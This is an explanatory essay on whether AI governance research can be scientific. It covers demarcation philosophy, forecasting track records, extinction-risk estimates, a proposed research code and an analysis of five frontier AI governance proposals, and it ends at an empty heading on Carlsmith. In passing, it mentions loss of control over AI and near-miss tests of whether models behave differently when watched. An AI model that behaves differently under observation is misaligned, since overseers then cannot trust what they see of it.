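# Is AI governance research a scientific field, and what methods should it use?

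## What do AI governance researchers study, and what would make it science?

AI governance researchers study the rules, institutions, incentives and decisions that shape how people develop and use artificial intelligence. One may compare licensing schemes for AI developers, while another measures public trust in AI companies or asks how two rival countries could verify an agreement. Much of their work concerns advanced AI, meaning present frontier systems and the more capable ones that many people expect to follow. Researchers in one branch, called strategy research, ask which problems and goals concerning advanced AI matter most and what broad course of action follows.

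Researchers disagree about whether AI governance research is a science or could become one. Some would build the field on formal models, which describe actors, choices and payoffs mathematically so that researchers can derive conclusions from them. Others think the field has more in common with history, law or strategy.

### The field since 2018

*AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018), from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, gave the field its outline. It described the field as the study of "how humanity can best navigate the transition to advanced AI systems". Dafoe, a political scientist, distinguished the technical question of how to build AI, which belongs to AI safety, from the study of the institutions and circumstances in which people build and use it, which belongs to governance. By "advanced" Dafoe meant substantially more capable than the systems of 2018, as present frontier systems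 already are.

Dafoe compared the agenda's three clusters to parts of building a city. Work on the technical landscape, which covers what AI can do and how fast it is improving, is like checking the price and strength of steel. AI politics is like dealing with developers, residents and businesses who want different things from the city and may harm one another in pursuing them. Ideal governance is like drawing the master plan. In slides from the following year, Dafoe (2019) added a fourth cluster, policy, for turning long-term goals into steps that someone could take soon.

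None of these clusters has a set method. For the technical landscape alone, Dafoe listed economic modelling, statistics, the history of technology, expert surveys, scenario planning and neuroscience as useful backgrounds. In *Governing the AI Revolution*, a talk at Stanford, he said that the work must draw on all of social science and on policy expertise. A fairly specific problem unites the field. Dafoe wrote the agenda for readers who already gave priority to extreme stakes, and added that focusing on extreme risks did not necessarily mean they were likely.

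The Oxford institute closed in 2024. By then, its governance group had become an independent organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI, which still presents Dafoe's *AI Governance* as an introduction to the field. *Advanced AI Governance* (Maas, 2023), on the website of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, is a later and much broader survey than Dafoe's. It sorts the literature by the purpose of each piece of work.

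Problem-clarifying work investigates what Maas calls strategic parameters, the features of the world that largely determine what kind of challenge advanced AI poses. Some are technical, such as how soon powerful systems will arrive. Others concern deployment (who will build the systems, with which inputs) or governance itself (what law already applies, how the public sees AI). Maas also includes lessons from historical cases, abstract models and wargames in this category. Option-identifying work lists the actors who could do something about the problem, the levers each of them holds, and the ways other people might influence how they use those levers. Prescriptive work recommends policy, from general advice on drafting good regulation to specific proposals for licences, pauses or new international bodies.

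Maas found more organised literature on the problem than on concrete proposals. Maas also estimates that the review covers at best about 70 per cent of the work on many of the questions, and probably less. This is partly because much important research in the field is never published, which is awkward for anyone who wants the field to be a science.

### Five kinds of claim

Maas's scheme sorts studies by purpose. To judge whether a study succeeds, a reader has to assess its claims separately, because a single policy paper usually makes several kinds of claims, and different kinds need different evidence. Dafoe's agenda contains at least five kinds, sometimes within a page of one another.

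A descriptive claim is about what is or was true. Dafoe reports a survey of AI experts by Katja Grace and colleagues, in which the median respondent gave roughly a 10 per cent chance that AI would outperform all humans at all tasks within a decade, and 25 per cent within two decades. This result describes what the experts believed, so it would still be true if all their forecasts were wrong. Establishing it requires a decent sample, a clear question and an accurate count.

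The same numbers can also be used predictively, to claim that such AI really had a 10 per cent chance of arriving within a decade. That forecast needs support from the forecaster's record or a sound account of what drives the outcome. Dafoe warned in a footnote that nobody had shown the respondents to be calibrated. (Events that a calibrated forecaster gives a 10 per cent chance happen about one time in ten.) Dafoe also noted that the respondents' knowledge of AI did not make them experts in forecasting.

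The agenda also says that misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals depart from human values, is probably much more dangerous if companies and countries are racing, since safety work takes time and money. This causal claim compares developers in a race with the same developers, at the same moment, without the race. Nobody observes the second case, which researchers call the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened had a policy or event been absent. To estimate it, researchers would need otherwise similar cases with less competition, or a well-supported account of how competition changes what developers do, since a count of accidents during races can't show what would have happened without them.

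Observation, on the other hand, cannot establish that governments ought to steer AI by the values people would hold if they understood themselves and the world better. Dafoe raises that possibility in the cluster on ideal governance. It is a normative claim, about what is good or right, so researchers have to support it with arguments. They can ask whether it follows from principles people accept, whether it has consequences people would reject, and whether a rival principle does better. Facts still matter to a lesser extent, for instance if nobody could find out what people would want with that better understanding.

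Strategic claims are the hardest to assess because they contain the other kinds of claim. Dafoe suggests building the principles and mechanisms that will matter in the long run into governance now, while the stakes are relatively low. This is good advice only if the stakes rise later (a prediction), early arrangements last (a causal claim), and the principles deserve to last (a normative claim). It must also be better than the alternatives, such as waiting until people understand more about the technology. A strategic claim can therefore fail even if most of its parts are sound. Whether work that produces such claims yields knowledge remains disputed.

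### What philosophers have meant by science

The demarcation problem is the question of what separates science from everything else. Laudan (1983), in *The Demise of the Demarcation Problem*, traced it to Aristotle, for whom science meant certainty derived from first principles. On that view, the mathematical astronomers of the Middle Ages were not doing science, because they made up models of planetary motion and compared the predictions with the sky, a method that could never give certainty. By the middle of the nineteenth century, most thinkers had accepted that scientific theories are fallible. Philosophers then tried to define science by its method, but could not agree on what that method was.

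Karl Popper's best-known answer is that a scientific theory must rule out some possible observations. Popper (1957), in *Science: Conjectures and Refutations*, recalled being a student in Vienna in 1919, surrounded by admirers of Marx, Freud and the psychologist Alfred Adler who were impressed that these theories could explain everything. Popper once described to Adler a child's case that did not seem to fit Adler's theory, and Adler immediately explained it by feelings of inferiority, without having seen the child. Popper thought the theory could explain a man who drowns a child and a man who dies trying to rescue one equally well. Einstein's theory of gravitation, by contrast, implied that stars close to the sun would appear slightly out of place during an eclipse. If the photographs of 1919 had shown no such shift, they would have counted against the theory.

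Popper concluded that a scientific theory must be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would count against it. In AI governance, the claim that racing raises the risk of disaster is hard to falsify when stated this broadly. A disaster during a race would seem to support it, but if none happened, its defenders could say that the world was lucky. Popper saw the same weakness in Adler's psychology. A narrower claim, that developers spend less time on safety testing when a rival catches up, is falsifiable because steady testing times under that pressure would count against it.

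Most people who now work on the question, though, agree that falsifiability fails as a definition of science, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pseudoscience and the Demarcation Problem*. One problem is that it is too broad. Astrology is falsifiable, because it makes claims that researchers have tested and refuted, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Science and Pseudo-Science* (2008) points out. Popper replied that a doctrine stops being scientific once its followers refuse to accept the refutation. This is reasonable, but it judges the followers' conduct instead of the theory.

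Thomas Kuhn spent a year among social scientists at a research centre in 1958–59 and was surprised by how openly they disagreed about which problems and methods were legitimate. Physicists and astronomers seldom had such disagreements, although Kuhn doubted that they had firmer answers. This contrast led Kuhn to argue in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that the natural sciences have paradigms. A paradigm, in this sense, is an achievement that a whole community accepts and that shows its members, for a while, what a good problem looks like and what counts as solving it.

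AI governance research has no paradigm in Kuhn's sense. Maas complains that people inside and outside the field are unclear about what its research programmes are, and it would be hard to name one study that all its researchers try to emulate. The lack of a paradigm does not show that one is on the way. Social scientists also thought of their fields as waiting for a paradigm, and according to the chapter *Kuhn's legacy*, they used Kuhn's pattern of development to present those fields as true sciences. Kuhn also admitted that the contrast between periods before and after a paradigm was much too schematic.

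The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought that Popper had misread how scientists behave, because they do not drop a theory just because a fact contradicts it. When Newton published his theory of gravitation, everyone in the field knew that it did not properly explain the moon's motion, but Newtonians kept working on it. *Science and Pseudoscience* (Lakatos, 1973) therefore proposes judging whole research programmes. Each has a hard core that its members refuse to give up, a protective belt of further assumptions that they adjust when something goes wrong, and a set of techniques for solving problems. A programme is progressive if its adjustments lead to predictions of new facts. Edmond Halley, for example, used Newton's theory to predict the return of a comet, which reappeared on schedule after both men had died. In a degenerating programme, researchers only patch the theory to fit what has already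 happened. Lakatos's example was the Marxists who explained why each of their predictions had failed.

Lakatos's standard is the most generous of the classic standards for a young field. He asked critics to treat new programmes leniently, since they may need decades before they predict anything. Waiting that long is a problem for AI governance. Researchers can also use their field's youth as an excuse for a long time, and Lakatos set no date when it stops being valid. His standard is useful for judging the field's direction by whether, when a forecast about AI policy fails, researchers revise their view in a way that gives them something new to look for or only explain the failure away.

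Laudan thought the search for a criterion of science was a mistake. A criterion would have to give conditions that every science meets and nothing else does, and Laudan could find none because the activities people call sciences are too varied. Having well-tested claims doesn't distinguish science, because carpenters have excellent evidence that a mitre joint is stronger than a flush joint, while parts of cosmology are highly speculative. Progress doesn't distinguish it either, since literary critics and military strategists can fairly claim to know more than their predecessors did fifty or a hundred years earlier. Laudan also noticed that philosophers tended to design their criteria to discredit particular targets, as Popper did with Marx and Freud. He thought they should ask instead what makes a belief well founded, and that once someone has answered that, the label "scientific" adds nothing.

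Not everyone fully agrees with Laudan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives one reason to keep a distinction. A palaeontologist who mistakes a dinosaur's thigh bone for a mammal's is wrong, and so is a creationist who believes that humans lived alongside *Tyrannosaurus*. But colleagues with good arguments will probably change the palaeontologist's mind, whereas creationism has ready-made ways of avoiding such arguments. Saying only that both beliefs are false leaves out this difference, which has less to do with either belief than with how the people around it handle mistakes.

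Part of the disagreement is about the English word "science," which mostly means the natural sciences and fields that resemble them. The German *Wissenschaft* also includes history and the study of literature. The same encyclopedia prefers this wider sense because Holocaust deniers misrepresent history in much the way that creationists misrepresent biology. If AI governance research turned out to be closer to history than to physics, a German speaker could still call it a *Wissenschaft*, but they would need to judge separately whether the research was good.

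### A standard from political science

*Designing Social Inquiry* (King, Keohane and Verba, 1994) offers a more practical standard. The three political scientists wanted to end a long dispute between colleagues who used quantitative methods and colleagues who studied a few cases closely. They argued that good research of both kinds follows the same logic, and that either kind is scientific when it has four characteristics.

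Scientific research has four characteristics. It aims at inference, which means using what one has observed to learn about something one has not. Collecting facts, however carefully, is not enough. Its procedures are public, so others can see how the researcher chose the evidence and reached the conclusion. Its conclusions are uncertain, and the researcher gives a reasonable estimate of how uncertain. Finally, its method makes it scientific, not its subject matter, so researchers can study almost anything this way.

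Even a claim about a single event can have consequences that researchers can check. King and colleagues give the example of the extinction of the dinosaurs, which happened once and doesn't fit easily into a class of similar events. If a meteorite caused it, a layer of rock of the right age should contain iridium, a metal common in meteorites and rare on earth. Geologists looked and found it, though volcanic eruptions could also explain the iridium. King and colleagues don't demand perfect data either. They argue that an urgent topic with little information is still worth studying as long as the researcher is honest about the uncertainty, and that collecting detailed data may not be the best response to an emergency.

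Robert Alford, in a 1995 review quoted in the University of Notre Dame's library guide to *Designing Social Inquiry*, wrote that the book presented standard statistical concepts and failed to extend them to qualitative research. King, Keohane and Verba (1995) replied to five other reviewers in *The Importance of Research Design in Political Science*, saying that these reviewers accepted the single logic of inference and had raised almost no objection to the practical procedures. Interpretive social scientists, who study what actions mean to the people involved, disagree with the book more deeply, and King and colleagues mostly avoid that disagreement. They tell readers who do not share the aim of descriptive and causal inference to look elsewhere. They also set aside questions about such things as legitimacy and obligation as philosophical. The standard therefore covers three of the five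 kinds of claim fairly well, strategic claims only in part, and normative claims not at all.

Where it does apply, AI governance research has an obvious weak point, because much of its important work is, according to Maas, unpublished or circulated only privately. King and colleagues remark that even a minor article contributes more than a great work that stays in a desk drawer. AI companies add to the problem when they keep their own research private. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the philosophers Liam Bright and Remco Heesen count commercial research as pseudoscientific if its owners prevent other researchers from seeing or evaluating it, even if its methods are flawless. That seems too strong, since a company's secret measurement may be accurate even though outsiders can't tell it from a careless one.

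### Four tests

If Laudan is right, it is more useful to ask several questions about a piece of research than to look for a single question that decides whether it is science. The four questions below are a working tool made for this report from the ideas above. None of the philosophers or political scientists discussed proposed them as a set.

1. Does the author state the assumptions? In this field they include views on how soon powerful AI will arrive and who will build it, which Maas identifies as the points on which rival approaches divide. They also include how sure the author is.
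2. Can other people check the reasoning? This is the demand for public procedures. It applies to a historical comparison or a legal argument as much as to a regression.
3. Could an observation count against the claim? The question is Popper's in a milder form. One awkward fact need not kill a theory, but if no fact could even lower anyone's confidence in it, evidence is not what holds it up.
4. Do researchers correct errors, so that results accumulate? Hansson (2024), a philosopher of science, counts the ability of science to correct itself as a group among its most important strengths. A single paper cannot pass or fail this test. One has to look at what happens in the years after it.

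Dafoe's use of the expert survey shows how these tests work. It does well on the first test because the footnote explains why the forecasts may be unreliable. Grace and her colleagues published the survey, so others can check the figures. Events can also contradict dated forecasts, though it would take many forecasts to judge anyone's calibration. In the same footnote, however, Dafoe adds informally that other, more careful approaches give a similar timeline. This may well be right, but Dafoe does not say which approaches these are or how the comparison went, so readers can only take the remark on trust, and nobody can find the mistake if it is wrong.

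The four tests apply more to some kinds of claim than to others. The third barely applies to a purely normative claim, and it would be a mistake to mark down a theory of legitimate government because no experiment bears on it, but the other three still apply. For a strategic claim, it makes sense to test the predictive and causal parts separately and then ask whether the author has explained how they together support the advice.

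Passing the third test does not make a claim true, either. Laudan insisted that being testable is no reason to believe a claim, since the claim that the earth is flat is testable too. Some knowledge also lies outside any such scheme. Hansson gives the example of conjuring, where conjurers have the best available knowledge and collected it without help from academics. Similarly, an experienced arms-control negotiator may know things about verifying an AI treaty that no published study contains. A government would be foolish to ignore that person, though it would have a hard time checking the advice.

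## Can claims about a technology without precedent be tested?

The third of the four tests is the hardest for AI governance research to pass. Some observation might count against a claim in principle, but often nobody can make that observation, or not in time for it to be useful. There are several obstacles, and how much each one matters depends on the claim.

### Why testing is hard

Suppose a government makes AI developers obtain licences, and no disaster follows. Researchers can't observe the counterfactual, the same country in the same years without licences, so they have no control group. Asking forecasters doesn't easily solve this problem, which Alexander (2026) illustrates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* with an American election. If the economy does badly after the Democrats win, that may be because voters turned to them when it was already failing. Governments might likewise pass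 licensing laws just as AI becomes more dangerous, and the laws would then seem to cause accidents. One approach is to test forecasters on the strategy game *Freeciv*, as the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how well people and machines predict, is doing. Researchers can load a saved game, change one thing and watch what follows. They can use this to test whether a forecaster tells causes from coincidences, but not to measure the effects of a licensing law.

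There are also only a handful of companies building frontier systems, and they watch one another closely, so a statistical comparison of how they respond to regulation would be very weak. But one company makes hundreds of decisions about testing, hiring and release dates, and a claim about competition can be tested against many of them. King and colleagues applied the same reasoning to the extinction of the dinosaurs. The decisions provide less evidence than their number suggests, because the same few managers are responsible for all of them.

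Some predictions are reflexive, meaning that publishing them changes whether they come true. If a warning about AI-assisted weapons leads companies to add safeguards that prevent an attack, the warning looks mistaken. The usual remedy is to forecast what would happen if nobody acted. A reader's comment on Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, notes that this is simple enough for asteroids. People would probably try to divert a large asteroid, but an estimate used to decide whether to prepare should leave that effort out. The reader thought AI had no such baseline, since companies make their systems controllable anyway in order to sell them. Forecasters can still compare two policies that somebody might adopt, and this comparison is usually what a government wants.

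Company secrecy can spoil a test even after researchers have designed it. A survey at the end of 2024 asked whether OpenAI would raise its own rating of how dangerously persuasive its models were. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its risk framework the following April, so the question was never answered, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. The company controlled both the evidence and the rating scale. Secrecy can be partial, however, and *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes four levels of disclosure. Researchers can publish everything, publish with dangerous details removed, share sensitive material only with vetted outsiders, or announce that they are withholding material and release it later. Drug companies do something similar when they publish trial protocols and side effects but not how to make the drug.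 Such disclosure depends on companies agreeing to it or a law requiring it.

The technology also changes faster than anyone can study it. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts how long a software task, measured by the time a human expert would need, AI would be able to complete with 80 per cent success by the end of the year. The best result was then 1.5 hours, and the experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the evaluator METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). Researchers can reduce this problem by studying things that outlast a particular model, such as a trend or the way regulators behave when they depend on companies for information. One advantage of fast change is that short-range forecasts can be checked quickly.

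The last obstacle is that governance often exists to prevent the event that would test it. An engineer can load a beam until it breaks, but as Navaie points out, nobody can ethically "test to failure" when the failure might be civilisation-wide. Researchers can study smaller failures and near misses instead. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, doubts that these give a usable frequency, because AI has caused too few deaths to establish a trend, and any trend would describe present AI, not the future systems people worry about. That seems right, but near misses can still test parts of the argument about AI risk, such as whether companies report incidents or whether models behave differently when someone is watching.

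### How geologists manage without experiments

Geologists can't rerun the past either. In 1999 Henry Gee, an editor of the journal *Nature*, concluded that hypotheses about the remote past are unscientific because no experiment can test them. The philosopher Cleland replied in *Historical science, experimental science, and the scientific method* (2001) that historical scientists test hypotheses differently from experimental scientists, but no less well.

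An experimenter usually tests one general hypothesis repeatedly, varying the surrounding conditions to check that nothing else produced the result. Historical scientists start with several rival explanations of a past event and look for a "smoking gun", a trace that one explanation accounts for better than the others. The iridium that King and colleagues described could have come from a meteorite or from inside the earth. Geologists then found shocked quartz in the same layer, in amounts that no known volcanic process could produce. They also had to establish that the dinosaurs died out fairly quickly around that time.

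Cleland explains why this works with an idea from the philosopher David Lewis, the asymmetry of overdetermination. An event usually leaves far more traces than anyone needs to infer that it happened. A murderer who wants to hide the crime has to remove every footprint, fingerprint and flake of skin separately, but could have prevented all of them by not firing the gun. But present conditions rarely determine what happens next. A little ash is enough to show that a volcano erupted, while predicting an eruption requires knowing about many conditions, any one of which might prevent it.

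The philosopher Derek Turner objected in *Local Underdetermination in Historical Science* (2005) that researchers may be unable to tell which hypothesis is true even when the past has left plenty of traces. He added in *Historical geology* (2013) that some good geology involves no search for a smoking gun, and that prediction matters more in geology than Cleland allows.

Cleland's method suits a good deal of AI governance research, because many of the field's claims are about the past. Suppose a company released a model before finishing its safety tests. It might have done so because of pressure from a rival, a demand from investors, or an honest belief that the model was safe. Each explanation predicts different emails, test logs and testimony, and a single document might show which is right. Unlike geologists studying rocks, however, researchers may find that a company has deleted messages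 or that its lawyers are withholding documents.

The same asymmetry makes claims about the future harder to test. A future loss of control over AI has left no traces, and predicting it is like predicting the eruption. Simulations don't remove the difficulty. Cleland describes early climate models in which a worldwide freeze was irreversible because the modellers had left out volcanoes, which would have kept venting carbon dioxide until the ice melted.

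Researchers can still test rival hypotheses against each other by looking for the earliest observation on which two views of the future disagree. In one forecasting tournament, participants estimated the probability that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists, meaning roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. Domain experts gave this 9 per cent and superforecasters, people with proven records of accurate prediction, gave it 1 per cent. The outcome will favour one group over the other on the pace of AI, which is only one step in an argument about catastrophe.

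### The case against probabilities of extinction

Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists, argue that estimates of existential risk from AI, by which they mainly mean the chance that it causes human extinction, are too unreliable for policy. They think governments owe an explanation to the people whose freedom they limit, for example by restricting the open release of AI models. They don't object to forecasting these risks as an academic exercise, or to putting probabilities on unique events in principle. They see three ways a forecaster could justify a number to a sceptic.

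The inductive way to estimate a risk is to count similar past events. Insurers, for example, estimate a driver's risk from accidents among similar drivers, called a reference class. Forecasters have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes for AI. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these is relevant to whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

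One can deduce the risk from a trusted model of how the world works. This partly works for asteroids, because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, physics relates an impact's energy to its frequency, and data from nuclear tests help show how much dust would ruin agriculture. The risk from AI depends on how the technology progresses and how people govern it, and no comparable theory covers either.

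The remaining option is subjective judgement. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, the median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent. Even after participants had spent months trying to persuade one another, the estimate of an AI expert at the 75th percentile was at least 100 times that of a superforecaster at the 25th.

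Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a track record is a poor way to tell who forecasts rare events better. In their thought experiment, two forecasters know the true probability of every event, and these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One reports them exactly, while the other never reports a probability below ε, set here at 1 per cent. The second forecaster is wrong about only a fraction ε of events, and only slightly wrong about those. Under the Brier score, which is the squared gap between forecast and outcome, the average difference between the two is about ε³. Each score varies far more than that by chance, so telling the forecasters apart takes on the order of 1/ε⁶ forecasts, or about a trillion. With the logarithmic score, another common measure, it takes about 1/ε⁴, or a hundred million.

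These figures assume that the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answer the same ones, most of the luck cancels out, and a rough calculation with the other assumptions unchanged gives about a hundred thousand questions, or about a thousand if every question concerns an event with a true chance below 1 per cent. Someone who exaggerates small risks could therefore be identified, given enough time and enough questions about rare events. It would still be uncertain whether skill at forecasting other rare events carries over to extinction.

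One reader replied to the essay that uncertainty about the risk weakens arguments against restrictions as well as arguments for them. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and they need some estimate of the risk to say so. They promised a later essay arguing for this claim. They also examine only reasons forecasters might exaggerate, because they think the burden of proof lies with people who want restrictions. That is a principle about legitimate government, and someone who thinks governments also owe their citizens protection could reject it without disputing anything about forecasting.

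Another possible response is to keep expert judgement but stop demanding a single probability. Lohn (2026) defends this approach in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, arguing that subjective assessments may be the best evidence available but that analysts have other tools for expressing uncertainty. The essay shows that a median of 3 per cent should not be treated as a measurement, but it gives no reason to think that the true risk is low.

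### Forecasts that have come due

Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones because these can be checked often enough for forecasters to build a track record. The 2022 tournament has begun to provide one. It had 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters and the rest experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and related subjects. They made and debated forecasts in four stages between June and October, with incentives for both accuracy and persuasive reasoning. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers.

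Both groups underestimated progress in AI, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Superforecasters had given the best scores that language models went on to achieve a probability of 9.3 per cent on a mathematics test, 7.2 per cent on a general knowledge test and 20.1 per cent on a reading test. Domain experts had given 21.4, 25 and 43.5 per cent. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. Superforecasters had given that a probability of 2.3 per cent and domain experts 8.6 per cent. These four errors are not independent, because anyone who underestimated language models in general would have got all four wrong.

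Forecasters were also too optimistic about some technologies. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were clearly more accurate than a sample of the educated public. But the typical individual forecaster did no better than two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but still didn't beat the rule that extended the trend.

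A later survey, which Epoch AI helped to analyse, asked 421 people to forecast 2025. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030.

| Measure | When forecast | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
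| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 0.38% | 2% | 0.625% |

The benchmark forecasts were mostly good, although OpenAI's o3 model raised some of the starting scores while the survey was open, including the FrontierMath score, which rose to 24 per cent. Forecasts of effects outside the laboratory were worse, and some were too high while others were too low. This matters because AI governance is mostly about those effects.

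In 2026 the underestimates grew. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts from the previous 18 months, including Todd's own. Todd had predicted 32 per cent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, more than most of the institute's expert panel, but AI reached 94 per cent by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of the year, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an unsolved problem of the stature of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054, but OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the prize problems in September 2026. Todd chose which forecasts to revisit, so they aren't a fair sample. They also include some successes,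 as most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic growth yet.

AI systems now forecast as well as the best human forecasters on some standard question sets. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that one such comparison uses human forecasts that have not been updated since July 2024. Either way, Alexander reports that AI forecasters have also underestimated AI progress.

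### From next year to the end of the century

So far, people's accuracy about 2025 gives little guidance on whose forecasts for 2100 to trust. In the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risk. In the survey for 2025, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well as people who expected them later. The tournament's accuracy scores covered only 38 questions and mixed AI with climate technology and weapons, so there may be a correlation for AI questions alone that the combined scores don't show. The next batch of questions can be scored in 2030.

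Short-range and long-range claims about AI concern different things. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes existential risk as a field with slow feedback and "elusive proxies" for long-run outcomes. A benchmark score in 2025 gives some evidence of how fast AI is improving. Whether people could keep control of a much more capable system depends on other facts, including how companies and governments respond, and nobody's forecasts of those have been scored.

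The record still counts against some long-range claims. Anyone who dismissed a risk because they thought the necessary capabilities were thirty years away can no longer dismiss it for that reason. But people who underestimated AI's progress did not necessarily underestimate its danger, since AI that progresses faster could still be controlled well or badly.

Forecasters have revised their views modestly. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the same panellists twice, about nine months apart, to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 means a technology as important as electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

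### Rules for claims that nobody can test to failure

If researchers can't directly test the most important outcomes, they can at least be strict about the claims they make. In July 2026 Navaie proposed a code for research on AI safety and alignment (making AI systems act compatibly with human values). The code uses the idea of severe testing, which comes from Popper and the philosopher Deborah Mayo. Under this idea, a claim gains support when it passes a test it would probably have failed if it were false, so passing many easy tests adds little support.

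Seven of the code's eight principles cover openness, full reporting of results and conflicts of interest, claims no stronger than the evidence, independent verification, care of data and models, adversarial review, and a running record of uncertainties. The eighth is called intellectual hygiene in one table and relevance to decisions in another, which suggests that the code is unfinished. The requirements are stricter when the stakes are higher. Someone exploring an idea need only label conjectures, list uncertainties and disclose conflicts, but claims used to justify deploying a system or making a governance decision must normally meet all eight principles.

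Navaie has limited but suggestive evidence that researchers need the code. In a pilot of ten alignment papers, nine discussed their limitations seriously, but none cited an independent check of its central claim. Navaie alone classified the papers, and by the paper's own figures, the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28 per cent. In a separate audit of eight influential papers, none contained a structured record of uncertainty. Navaie says that independent verification also scored near zero throughout, but the audit's table shows partial credit for several groups of papers. Navaie acknowledges that nobody has yet shown that following the code makes research more reliable.

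Several of the principles would suit AI governance research with little change. An author who recommends licensing could say which parts of the argument are conjecture, who paid for the work, what privileged access to a company it relied on, and what finding would change the recommendation. A second team, told to look for mistakes, could recode the historical cases or check the legal reading. Authors who rely on confidential interviews could record what they are withholding and when they will reconsider releasing it, which would ease the field's problem with unpublished work.

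Other parts of the code transfer badly. Preregistering a hypothesis means little if a historian has already read the archive, and nobody can replicate a treaty negotiation. The code also requires researchers to treat every safety claim as false until it survives scrutiny. That rule suits a laboratory's claim that its model is harmless, because the burden of proof plainly falls on the laboratory. But in a dispute over whether to license AI developers, each side makes a claim about safety, and the rule doesn't settle which of them has to prove it.

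## How can the assumptions behind a governance proposal be made explicit?

People who argue over licences for AI developers usually rely on claims that they never write down. Someone who wants licences, for example, assumes that a regulator could tell a dangerous model from a safe one. Researchers can make such assumptions explicit in several ways that don't require a full formal model of the actors and their choices, and the simplest is careful reading.

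### What five proposals take for granted

Narayanan, Ji and colleagues (2025) read five American proposals in this way in *AI Governance at the Frontier*, which they wrote for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. (Mina Narayanan is not the Narayanan who wrote with Kapoor about extinction probabilities.) The proposals were: OpenAI's 2023 statement of its approach to frontier risk; Zero Trust AI Governance, from the AI Now Institute and two other civil society groups; a paper by 24 scholars on regulation; a framework from four US senators; and SB-1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024.

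In this analysis, an assumption is a condition that must be true for a proposal to work. To find assumptions, the Center's researchers asked four questions of each proposal (why govern, what to govern, who governs, and how) and then looked at how the answers fit together. SB-1047, for instance, relied on outside auditors (who) to check that developers complied with the law (how). The bill could therefore work only if there were enough competent auditors with enough access to the companies. Comparing the "how" with the "why" also raises the question of whether audits would make the disasters named in the bill less likely.

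Questions like these can show where a plan is fragile. For example, OpenAI said in its statement that its Superalignment team would work on aligning superintelligent AI, but it disbanded the team the following May.

The five proposals agreed most about institutions. All five relied on safety standards or risk management frameworks, on companies disclosing information about development, and on some way for developers, users and government to share information. Four relied on a working system of outside auditors, and four on a government with enough technical staff for tasks such as setting standards. Several of these conditions don't hold yet. The Center's researchers cite work showing that auditors often lack independence and that audit standards are poorly scoped, and nobody has standardised the reporting of AI incidents.

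There was much less agreement about techniques. Only two or three proposals relied on watermarking AI output, and the same was true of preventing the theft of models, tracing harms to their source, and monitoring who uses large amounts of computing power. Only OpenAI's statement left most oversight to industry, and only it concentrated on risks after a model's release. SB-1047 alone assumed that a developer can shut a model down completely.

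Two groups can also fear the same thing and still want different laws. The 24 scholars and the sponsors of SB-1047 both worried about catastrophes. But the scholars wanted licences for frontier models, which the bill did not include, and they did not ask for the reports that the bill required from companies that sell computing power.

Narayanan and colleagues suggest that governments start with the assumptions that all five proposals share. Money spent on channels for reporting information would help whichever proposal is adopted. This is sensible advice, but agreement among five proposals is poor evidence that an assumption is true. And if all five rely on the same few auditors, adopting several at once could overwhelm them.

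The method is hard to apply when a proposal doesn't address an issue. Two of the proposals don't discuss whether companies can prevent the theft of their models, and their authors may have thought the problem unimportant or too far from being solved. The Center's researchers also left out the question of when to govern, because the proposals rarely specify the order of their measures. As a result, it is often unclear whether an author believed that good auditors already existed or expected them to exist by the time they were needed.

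Listing more assumptions also does little to show how likely a plan is to work. According to the report's appendix, a proposal's assumptions have to hold together, but the appendix leaves that analysis to others. If a plan needs six independent conditions, each 90 per cent likely, the chance that all six hold is only 53 per cent.

### Carlsmith's six premises

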